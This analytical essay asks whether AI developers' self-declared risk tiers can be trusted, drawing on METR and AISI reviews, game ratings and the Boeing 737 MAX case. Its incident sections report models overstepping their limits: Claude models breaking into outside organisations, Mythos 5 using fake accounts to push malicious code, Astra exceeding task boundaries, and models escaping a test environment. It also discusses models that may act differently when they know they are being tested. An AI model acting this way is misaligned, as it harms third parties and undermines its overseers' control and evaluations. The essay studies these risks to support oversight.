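According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which covers the main items on California's list. It is less clear whether the figure includes synthetic data or, for a Claude model built on an earlier one, the earlier model's training. If Anthropic's count matches the legal one, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models in California, and SB 53 does not require a report when the company releases them. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway. SB 53 still covers the company if it has trained even one model above the limit, and Nesov thinks its largest models probably exceed it.

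The same disclosure would not by itself take these models out of the EU's tier. A training total of 9 × 10²⁵ operations is nine times the EU threshold. Kaplan gave no lower bound, so some of the smaller models could be below the threshold. Developers near it have some room for error, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that honestly estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

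No outsider has confirmed Anthropic's figures, and they make the company look efficient. But it doesn't seem to be using them to escape regulation. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic has been proposing since June that the limit for large developers be cut to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also said that the higher limit had left an incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging Face outside the rules.

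A fixed compute limit covers less each year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Reinforcement learning can also add abilities that a measure of the original training run doesn't capture. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after their original training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

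McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. That would catch efficient but dangerous models that a compute limit misses. It would also make regulators rely more on developers' judgement. Regulators can check a count of operations against chip and electricity records, but they have no similar records to check whether a model "significantly helps" a novice.

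## How have frontier developers' reports held up when outsiders checked?

The Australian auditors drew 432 games at random, so they could estimate how often ratings were wrong. Nobody can yet estimate how often frontier developers' reports are wrong. Only about a dozen companies have published capability thresholds, and outsiders have closely examined the evidence behind only a few of their reports, mostly those by Anthropic and OpenAI. These cases do show how a report can go wrong.

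### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended.

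The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 1 percent chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model is ten times as likely to be able to cause a catastrophe when misaligned, the overall risk rises to 1 percent, even if it is no more likely to be misaligned.

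METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone having noticed. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It says that each reason makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the four were independent and each cut the odds to a third, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of what they were. But confidence is hard to reach because a model that was good at hiding its aims might undermine several of the reasons at once, and the four together would then provide little more evidence than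 one.

Jurkovic and her colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight." They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the reasoning but not the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, which did not alter its conclusions.

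The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

Anthropic had already conceded part of METR's case, acknowledging in its report that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Both organizations considered the risk low in July 2026, but they disagreed about how much the evidence could prove.

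### Right conclusions from weak evidence

METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model.

In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also said that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

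METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared by then, including METR's own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

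The other reviews were similar. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the same was true of Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear. In November, it also agreed that the risk from automated research was low as of mid-July.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews. This is a better record than the questionnaire's 81 percent in Australia, but the comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should. All five reviews concern one company and come from one reviewer. A rating of "low" was also likely to be right for these models even if Anthropic had gathered no evidence, just as a developer who rated every puzzle game G without looking would usually be right. A model whose risk is not low will be a harder test.

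A second METR team had much deeper access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the team could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they cannot weigh the missing evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

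In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the companies. She accepts that trade secrets will limit this.

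### A high rating that held up

OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model the highest rating in its own policy, "Critical", for cyberattack ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

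GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released at this level, and the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. AISI had hardened the range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and had not planted a way in. Both models broke in without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

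AISI says the result supports the Critical rating. It fits the second part of OpenAI's definition best, because the models attacked a hardened target from start to finish. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful requests. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the result doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from the version on sale.

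AISI's earlier ranges had similar gaps. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A real company might have noticed the intruder and disconnected it.

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, which is closer to the first part of the definition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

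| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was much stronger than its predecessor, but it failed every challenge in the top category. These figures alone would not prove that the model can exploit flaws of every severity in many critical systems. Such categories are also rough, since both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones.

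OpenAI's rating was therefore well founded, at least under the second part of the definition. It is also the clearest recent case in which a developer put its own model in the top tier and an outside body's own test supported the decision. The rating brought OpenAI extra duties, so it is some evidence of honesty. But a Critical rating also advertises the model as powerful, a benefit that a game developer doesn't get from a gore warning.

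OpenAI's description of Astra's behaviour has less support. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the company said Astra excelled at "respecting task boundaries", but independent tests found that it sometimes went beyond its assigned task. OpenAI may still be right that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but the company's announcement did not mention the violations.

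### How the set-up changes a score

A developer and an outsider can test the same model, report different scores and both be telling the truth. AISI's results on an earlier range, "The Last Ones", show how. The range simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and AISI gives enough detail to describe its performance in three ways:

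| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Did it ever finish? | Yes |
| How often did it finish? | 3 of 10 attempts (30%) |
| How much did it complete on average? | 22 of 32 steps (69%) |

A company could choose the first measure if it were selling the model to security teams, or the second if it wanted the model to look harmless.

Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model completes an attack 30 percent of the time, it has a 70 percent chance of failing a single attempt. The chance that every attempt fails drops to 34 percent with three attempts (0.7³) and about 3 percent with ten. A developer whose only attempt fails can truthfully report that its model did not complete the attack, even though the model is capable of it.

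The token budget also affects what a test finds. AISI let some models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt and plotted their progress as they used more. A tester who stops at 10 million may miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

Developers' published benchmark scores have differed from independent ones. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. The released o3 also differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score close to Epoch's, but news coverage focused on the higher one.

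Meta's case was closer to misleading. In April 2025 it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, and the model came second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled the version it entered "experimental" and disclosed that it was tuned for conversation, but many readers missed this.

In both cases the developer had reason to want a high score. On a test of dangerous abilities it may prefer a low one, and the same choices can be used to lower the score. A reader can compare the two kinds of test in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. If the developer allowed many attempts and a large budget on the mathematics benchmark but only one attempt on the cyberattack test, a low score on the cyberattack test deserves little weight.

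### Missing and late reports

Some developers have released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the first model card for it (a short form of system card) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

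OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so would not get one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). By placing its own model in a lower tier, OpenAI exempted itself from the duty to report. The classification may well have been right, since OpenAI already had more capable models, but without a report outsiders had less evidence to judge it by.

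Companies' published reports often give too little detail for readers to judge their tests of biological and cyber dangers. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, implied that a model was safe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests of chemical, biological and similar knowledge, but it gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

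Stein-Perlman's verdicts are one critic's judgement, but others saw the same gap. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts, some from frontier companies, to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They ask developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision.

Two broader indexes grade companies on what they disclose and do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies rather than from greater secrecy. The companies disclosed especially little about training data and about computing power, which the legal thresholds depend on.

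The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. The panel graded safety practices as well as disclosure. A low grade in either index is weak evidence that a company's statements are false, because a company can score badly by saying nothing.

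### Incidents that the reports missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests of the models' cyber abilities. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions.

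The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed this in August while gathering material to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its February report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and METR published its March review of that report, before Anthropic knew that the model had broken into somebody else's system. Both documents could therefore have been accurate and still lacked an important fact.

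Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search was far more thorough, though it relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others.

Anthropic also later retreated from its interpretation of the incidents, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It had told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the letter in a public list of its failings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled it better, but defended its wider record, citing its support for SB 53 and its costly biological safeguards. The letter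 comes closer than anything else in these cases to a misleading statement about risk, but it offered an explanation of known events and did not conceal them.

Outsiders saw the same problem more directly when AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

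Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test and changing their behaviour.

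### Three disputes about OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyberattack ability, which the group did not dispute. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke the law, which requires it to follow its framework.

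OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both high cyber ability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had used indirect tests and found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

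Critics thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release. OpenAI may have meant the narrower rule, but readers could only go by the published text. The dispute shows that a developer can declare the right tier and still avoid some of that tier's duties by interpreting them narrowly.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he was unusually well placed to know how the reports were produced. But "broken" could mean rushed tests, ignored warnings or poor management, and his remark does not identify a false result in any report.

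The third dispute concerns the summer's hacking incidents, which involved both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The European Commission's AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

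Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the record, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. As Stanciuc describes the opposing view, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption holds, the Commission may have no power to punish a developer for the kind of accident that reveals how dangerous a model is.

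### How the cases divide

The cases fall into four groups, although some of them could go in more than one:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sound report | OpenAI's Critical rating for the Astra models; Anthropic's generally clear evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Weak test or argument | Anthropic's February survey; its August case against misalignment; biological and cyber results published without explanation |
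| Omission or delay | The late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4; the monitoring examples that Anthropic withheld; the incident from January |
| False or misleading statement | The miscounted survey answer; Anthropic's letter to Congress |

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and the Commission's inquiries don't belong in any row yet, because no authority has ruled on them. None of the cases shows a developer declaring a tier it believed was too low. Such a case would also be the hardest to find, since an outsider would need both the hidden test result and proof that the company's leaders had seen it.

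That leaves about ten cases, which are not a random sample. Anthropic appears most often, largely because it invited METR to review its reports and let METR publish the criticism. xAI appears once, for a late model card. A company that publishes little and allows no reviewers gives outsiders almost nothing to check, so the fact that it isn't on the list of weak arguments doesn't show that its arguments are better.

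## Which lessons from game ratings carry over to AI, and which do not?

Ratings boards have audited hundreds of games at random and thousands more on suspicion. For frontier models there are only about ten published cases, and no authority has yet ruled on a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. It is tempting to borrow the evidence from games, but it helps only where classifying an AI system resembles rating a game. This table compares the two on six features that affect how often developers choose the wrong tier and how much harm follows:

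| Feature | Games and apps | Systems under the AI Act | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider see the deciding fact in the finished product? | Usually, by playing | Partly, from the product and its marketing | Only through expensive tests, which can miss it |
| How clear is the standard? | Detailed, with many past board decisions | A legal list with draft examples and no rulings | Broad wording, mostly the developer's own |
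| Does the true answer cost the developer? | Little for gore, more for loot boxes | Probably thousands of euros per system | Possibly a delayed release and costly safeguards |
| How many products are there per checker? | Hundreds of thousands a year for a small staff | Unknown, but probably many | Few, though each takes far more work |
| Does the product change after classification? | Sometimes | Often | Often, and others can change it too |
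| Can somebody correct an error in time? | Usually | Usually, though too late for some people | Perhaps not |

### Systems under the AI Act

An official can check a recruitment tool in much the same way as a game. Anyone who tries the tool or reads the sales brochure can usually see whether it scores applicants. It is harder to see how much an employer relies on the scores. Coverage under New York City's hiring law depends on that reliance, so outsiders could not tell which employers the law covered.

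The lesson about unclear terms carries over well to AI. Game developers disagreed with the Australian Classification Board about blood and gore, and engineers who tried out the AI Act's categories had trouble with "safety component". Both groups misread technical terms that looked like ordinary ones. Australian officials learned from audits which questions confused people, but authorities under the AI Act can't learn this way until they have decided some real cases.

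Game developers' caution is less likely to carry over to AI. A developer that overstated the gore in a free game lost little, but the high-risk class costs an AI provider 5 to 9 percent of an average system's value, by the European Commission's 2021 estimates. Loot boxes are a better comparison because declaring them could reduce a developer's sales, though the comparison is still loose because most of the unlabelled games on Google Play were exempt.

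The difference between random audits and targeted checks applies fully to AI, because it is a matter of arithmetic. Authorities will have to take it into account, since the EU probably has far more high-risk systems than they can examine closely.

Authorities can correct most classification errors under the AI Act, as boards can with games, but the errors may last longer. A parent who sees gore in a game rated G can complain the same evening. A nurse applying for a job may never learn that software ranked her last, and a correction two years later won't give her the job.

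### Frontier models

An auditor can learn what a game contains by viewing every scene, since its content is the same whether or not an auditor is playing, but no amount of testing shows everything a frontier model can do. The model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and testers may fail to bring out abilities that it has.

Auditors can also compare a game developer's rating with the Australian Board's official decision. Frontier AI developers write most of their own thresholds, and Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research twice in 2026. If a developer and an outsider disagree about whether a model "significantly helps" a novice make a weapon, no board settles the question. An error rate like the one from the Australian trial would therefore be hard even to define.

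AI developers' incentives are also more mixed, because a high tier costs them money but makes the model look powerful. The loot box results suggest that developers under-declare when accurate answers would cost them money, but they don't show what happens when those answers would also help promote the product.

Because there are few frontier developers, a well-funded institute could examine every important new model, whereas Australian officials can check only a small share of questionnaire ratings. The institute still could not measure a low error rate precisely. If it examined 30 models and agreed with the developer's tier every time, it could only just rule out an error rate of 10 percent, since developers who were wrong that often would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of classifying all 30 correctly. An error rate of 10 percent would be alarming for models that might help somebody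 build a biological weapon.

Rating boards can tolerate many wrong ratings because they can correct the worst ones later. A frontier developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen, or undo an attack the model has already assisted. So a single serious misclassification could matter more than the average accuracy of all the other classifications.

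### Advertisements, tools and further training

Some Australian games had the wrong rating because of advertisements for other games. Similarly, a developer may classify its AI system correctly, but the tier can become wrong when other people change the system or use it for something else. A hospital can use a program meant for writing CVs to rank applicants. A customer can connect a frontier model to a web browser or a company's databases, and anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further, perhaps to remove its safeguards.

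An advertisement doesn't change the game it appears in, so the original rating is right again once the advertisement is removed. A tool, however, can change what an AI model is able to do. For example, a model that can write an attack program but can't run it becomes more dangerous when it is given access to a computer. A ratings board can judge an advertisement on its own, but a tester has to try the model and the tool together.

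The two systems also assign responsibility differently. The Australian Board counted the advertisement towards the game's rating, whereas under the AI Act the hospital can become the provider. The AI Act's approach is fairer to the original company, but the hospital may not realise that it has anything to classify. Frontier developers can at least test their models with the tools customers are likely to add, while a game developer can hardly predict every advertisement.

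### A closer match for frontier AI

Aircraft certification resembles frontier AI more closely than game ratings do. Few companies build airliners, it takes specialists to judge a design, and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers' employees. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces the practice to the 1920s. An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Boeing has had delegated authority to work on both. The FAA considers the employees who do this work "legally distinct" from their employer.

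As with games, the FAA delegates partly because it is short of staff. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 employees and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. The office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40 employees. According to Elias, the FAA argues that delegating routine tasks lets it concentrate on new and safety-critical technology. This works only if somebody correctly identifies what is new and safety-critical, and for the 737 MAX the FAA relied on Boeing to do so.

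### How Boeing classified its flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

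The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew on Boeing's internal records to write *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to their minutes, emphasising a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An employee whom the FAA had authorised to represent it agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this employee told the FAA.

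Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny, and the FAA did not correct this. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it.

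Boeing had a large financial reason to play down the MCAS software. Under a contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The 2013 minutes show that employees were thinking about the cost of certification and training, though the contract does not prove that money determined every decision about MCAS.

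Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS would seldom activate, but in 2016 it gave the software more power to push the nose down. It did not send the FAA documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change anyway. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked a different group of FAA officials to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They agreed, and did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

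In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least six internal documents mentioned the result between 2015 and 2018, and at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

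Nobody has found a comparable case at a frontier developer, but the Boeing case came to light only after two crashes and an 18-month investigation. The committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. METR's reviewers based their October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment argument solely on the company's own report. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

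### What the inquiries blamed

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. The FAA's certification engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

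The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and it may have assigned too few specialists. Boeing had also not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design changed.

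The panel also heard of undue pressure on the employees who represented the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived such pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A frontier developer's safety staff could face the same conflict, since they work for the company that wants to release the model they are assessing.

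These inquiries examined the MAX because it had crashed, so like targeted checks, they show how delegation can fail but not how often it does. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, US airlines had recorded one passenger death in more than ten years, and manufacturers' employees had done much of the work of certifying the planes they flew. Frontier AI has no comparable safety record, good or bad.

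### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Several of its provisions correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS:

| What went wrong | What the law now requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing presented MCAS as part of an existing system | Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command |
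| Boeing did not document the 2016 redesign for the FAA | Manufacturers must disclose design changes and new information that materially alter what they told the FAA |
| The FAA handed final approval back to Boeing | The FAA must first check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical feature, unless the task is routine |
| The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS | Manuals must describe such systems and what to do if they fail |
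| Employees who represented the FAA felt pressure | Interfering with their duties is illegal, and the FAA must approve new representatives |

The disclosure rule leaves less to the manufacturer's judgement. It is much easier to establish whether new software can push the aircraft's nose down by itself than whether the software is "significant". The old test of significance resembles a frontier developer's judgement that a model "significantly helps" a novice, while the disclosure rule is more like a ratings questionnaire that asks whether a game contains blood.

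A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is about what Boeing would have lost on one aircraft for Southwest, so the fine alone would be a weak deterrent. The FAA can also refuse to certify the design, which would cost far more. California's SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum for large AI developers, but it doesn't require them to get a model approved before release.

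### How Boeing regained some authority

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this authority, and FAA inspectors and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the inspectors and Boeing reached similar findings, and the FAA restored the full authority in July 2026.

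Alternating weeks allow a reasonably fair comparison, because aircraft finished in one week should be much like those finished in the next. The results would be more convincing if Boeing had not known in advance whose turn it was. Airways notes that the decision covers individual aircraft, not designs. Checking finished aircraft would not have revealed the main flaw in MCAS, because that flaw was part of the approved design.

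The FAA has kept a larger role in judging designs. When it approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that took that long to review each one would stop most releases.

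### Is the ratings evidence relevant at all?

A sceptic could argue that evidence from game ratings is worse than no evidence. Most game developers had little to gain from a false answer and no training in Australian standards, whereas frontier developers have billions of dollars at stake and expert staff. An average across hundreds of thousands of mostly harmless games cannot predict a rare and disastrous misjudgement about one model. It may also be falsely reassuring, because game developers had almost nothing to lose by being cautious.

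The sceptic is right that neither the 81 percent accuracy in the Australian trial nor the three omissions its auditors found can serve as an estimate for AI. But the ratings evidence also shows how errors arise and how checks miss them, and both happened at Boeing, an expert company with a great deal at stake. A check aimed at violent games can miss a game with undeclared gore. Similarly, MCAS did not receive close review because Boeing had not called it significant. Advertisements made some ratings outdated, just as the 2016 redesign made Boeing's safety assessments outdated.

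Rating a game is also easier than classifying an AI system's risk on most of the six features. Auditors could see the content, a board had defined the tiers, and developers had little reason to lie, yet about one rating in five differed from the Board's. It would be rash to assume without evidence that AI developers do better. Expertise might help them, as it seems to have helped Netflix, but Netflix also learned from the Board's corrections, and frontier developers have no board to correct them.

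## What kind of checking would make a self-declared tier believable?

An outside audit adds little if the company can pick an auditor who will agree with it. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state pollution regulator to change how auditors got their work and pay, and measured whether they became more honest.

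### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an annual audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

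The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they reported.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
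- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

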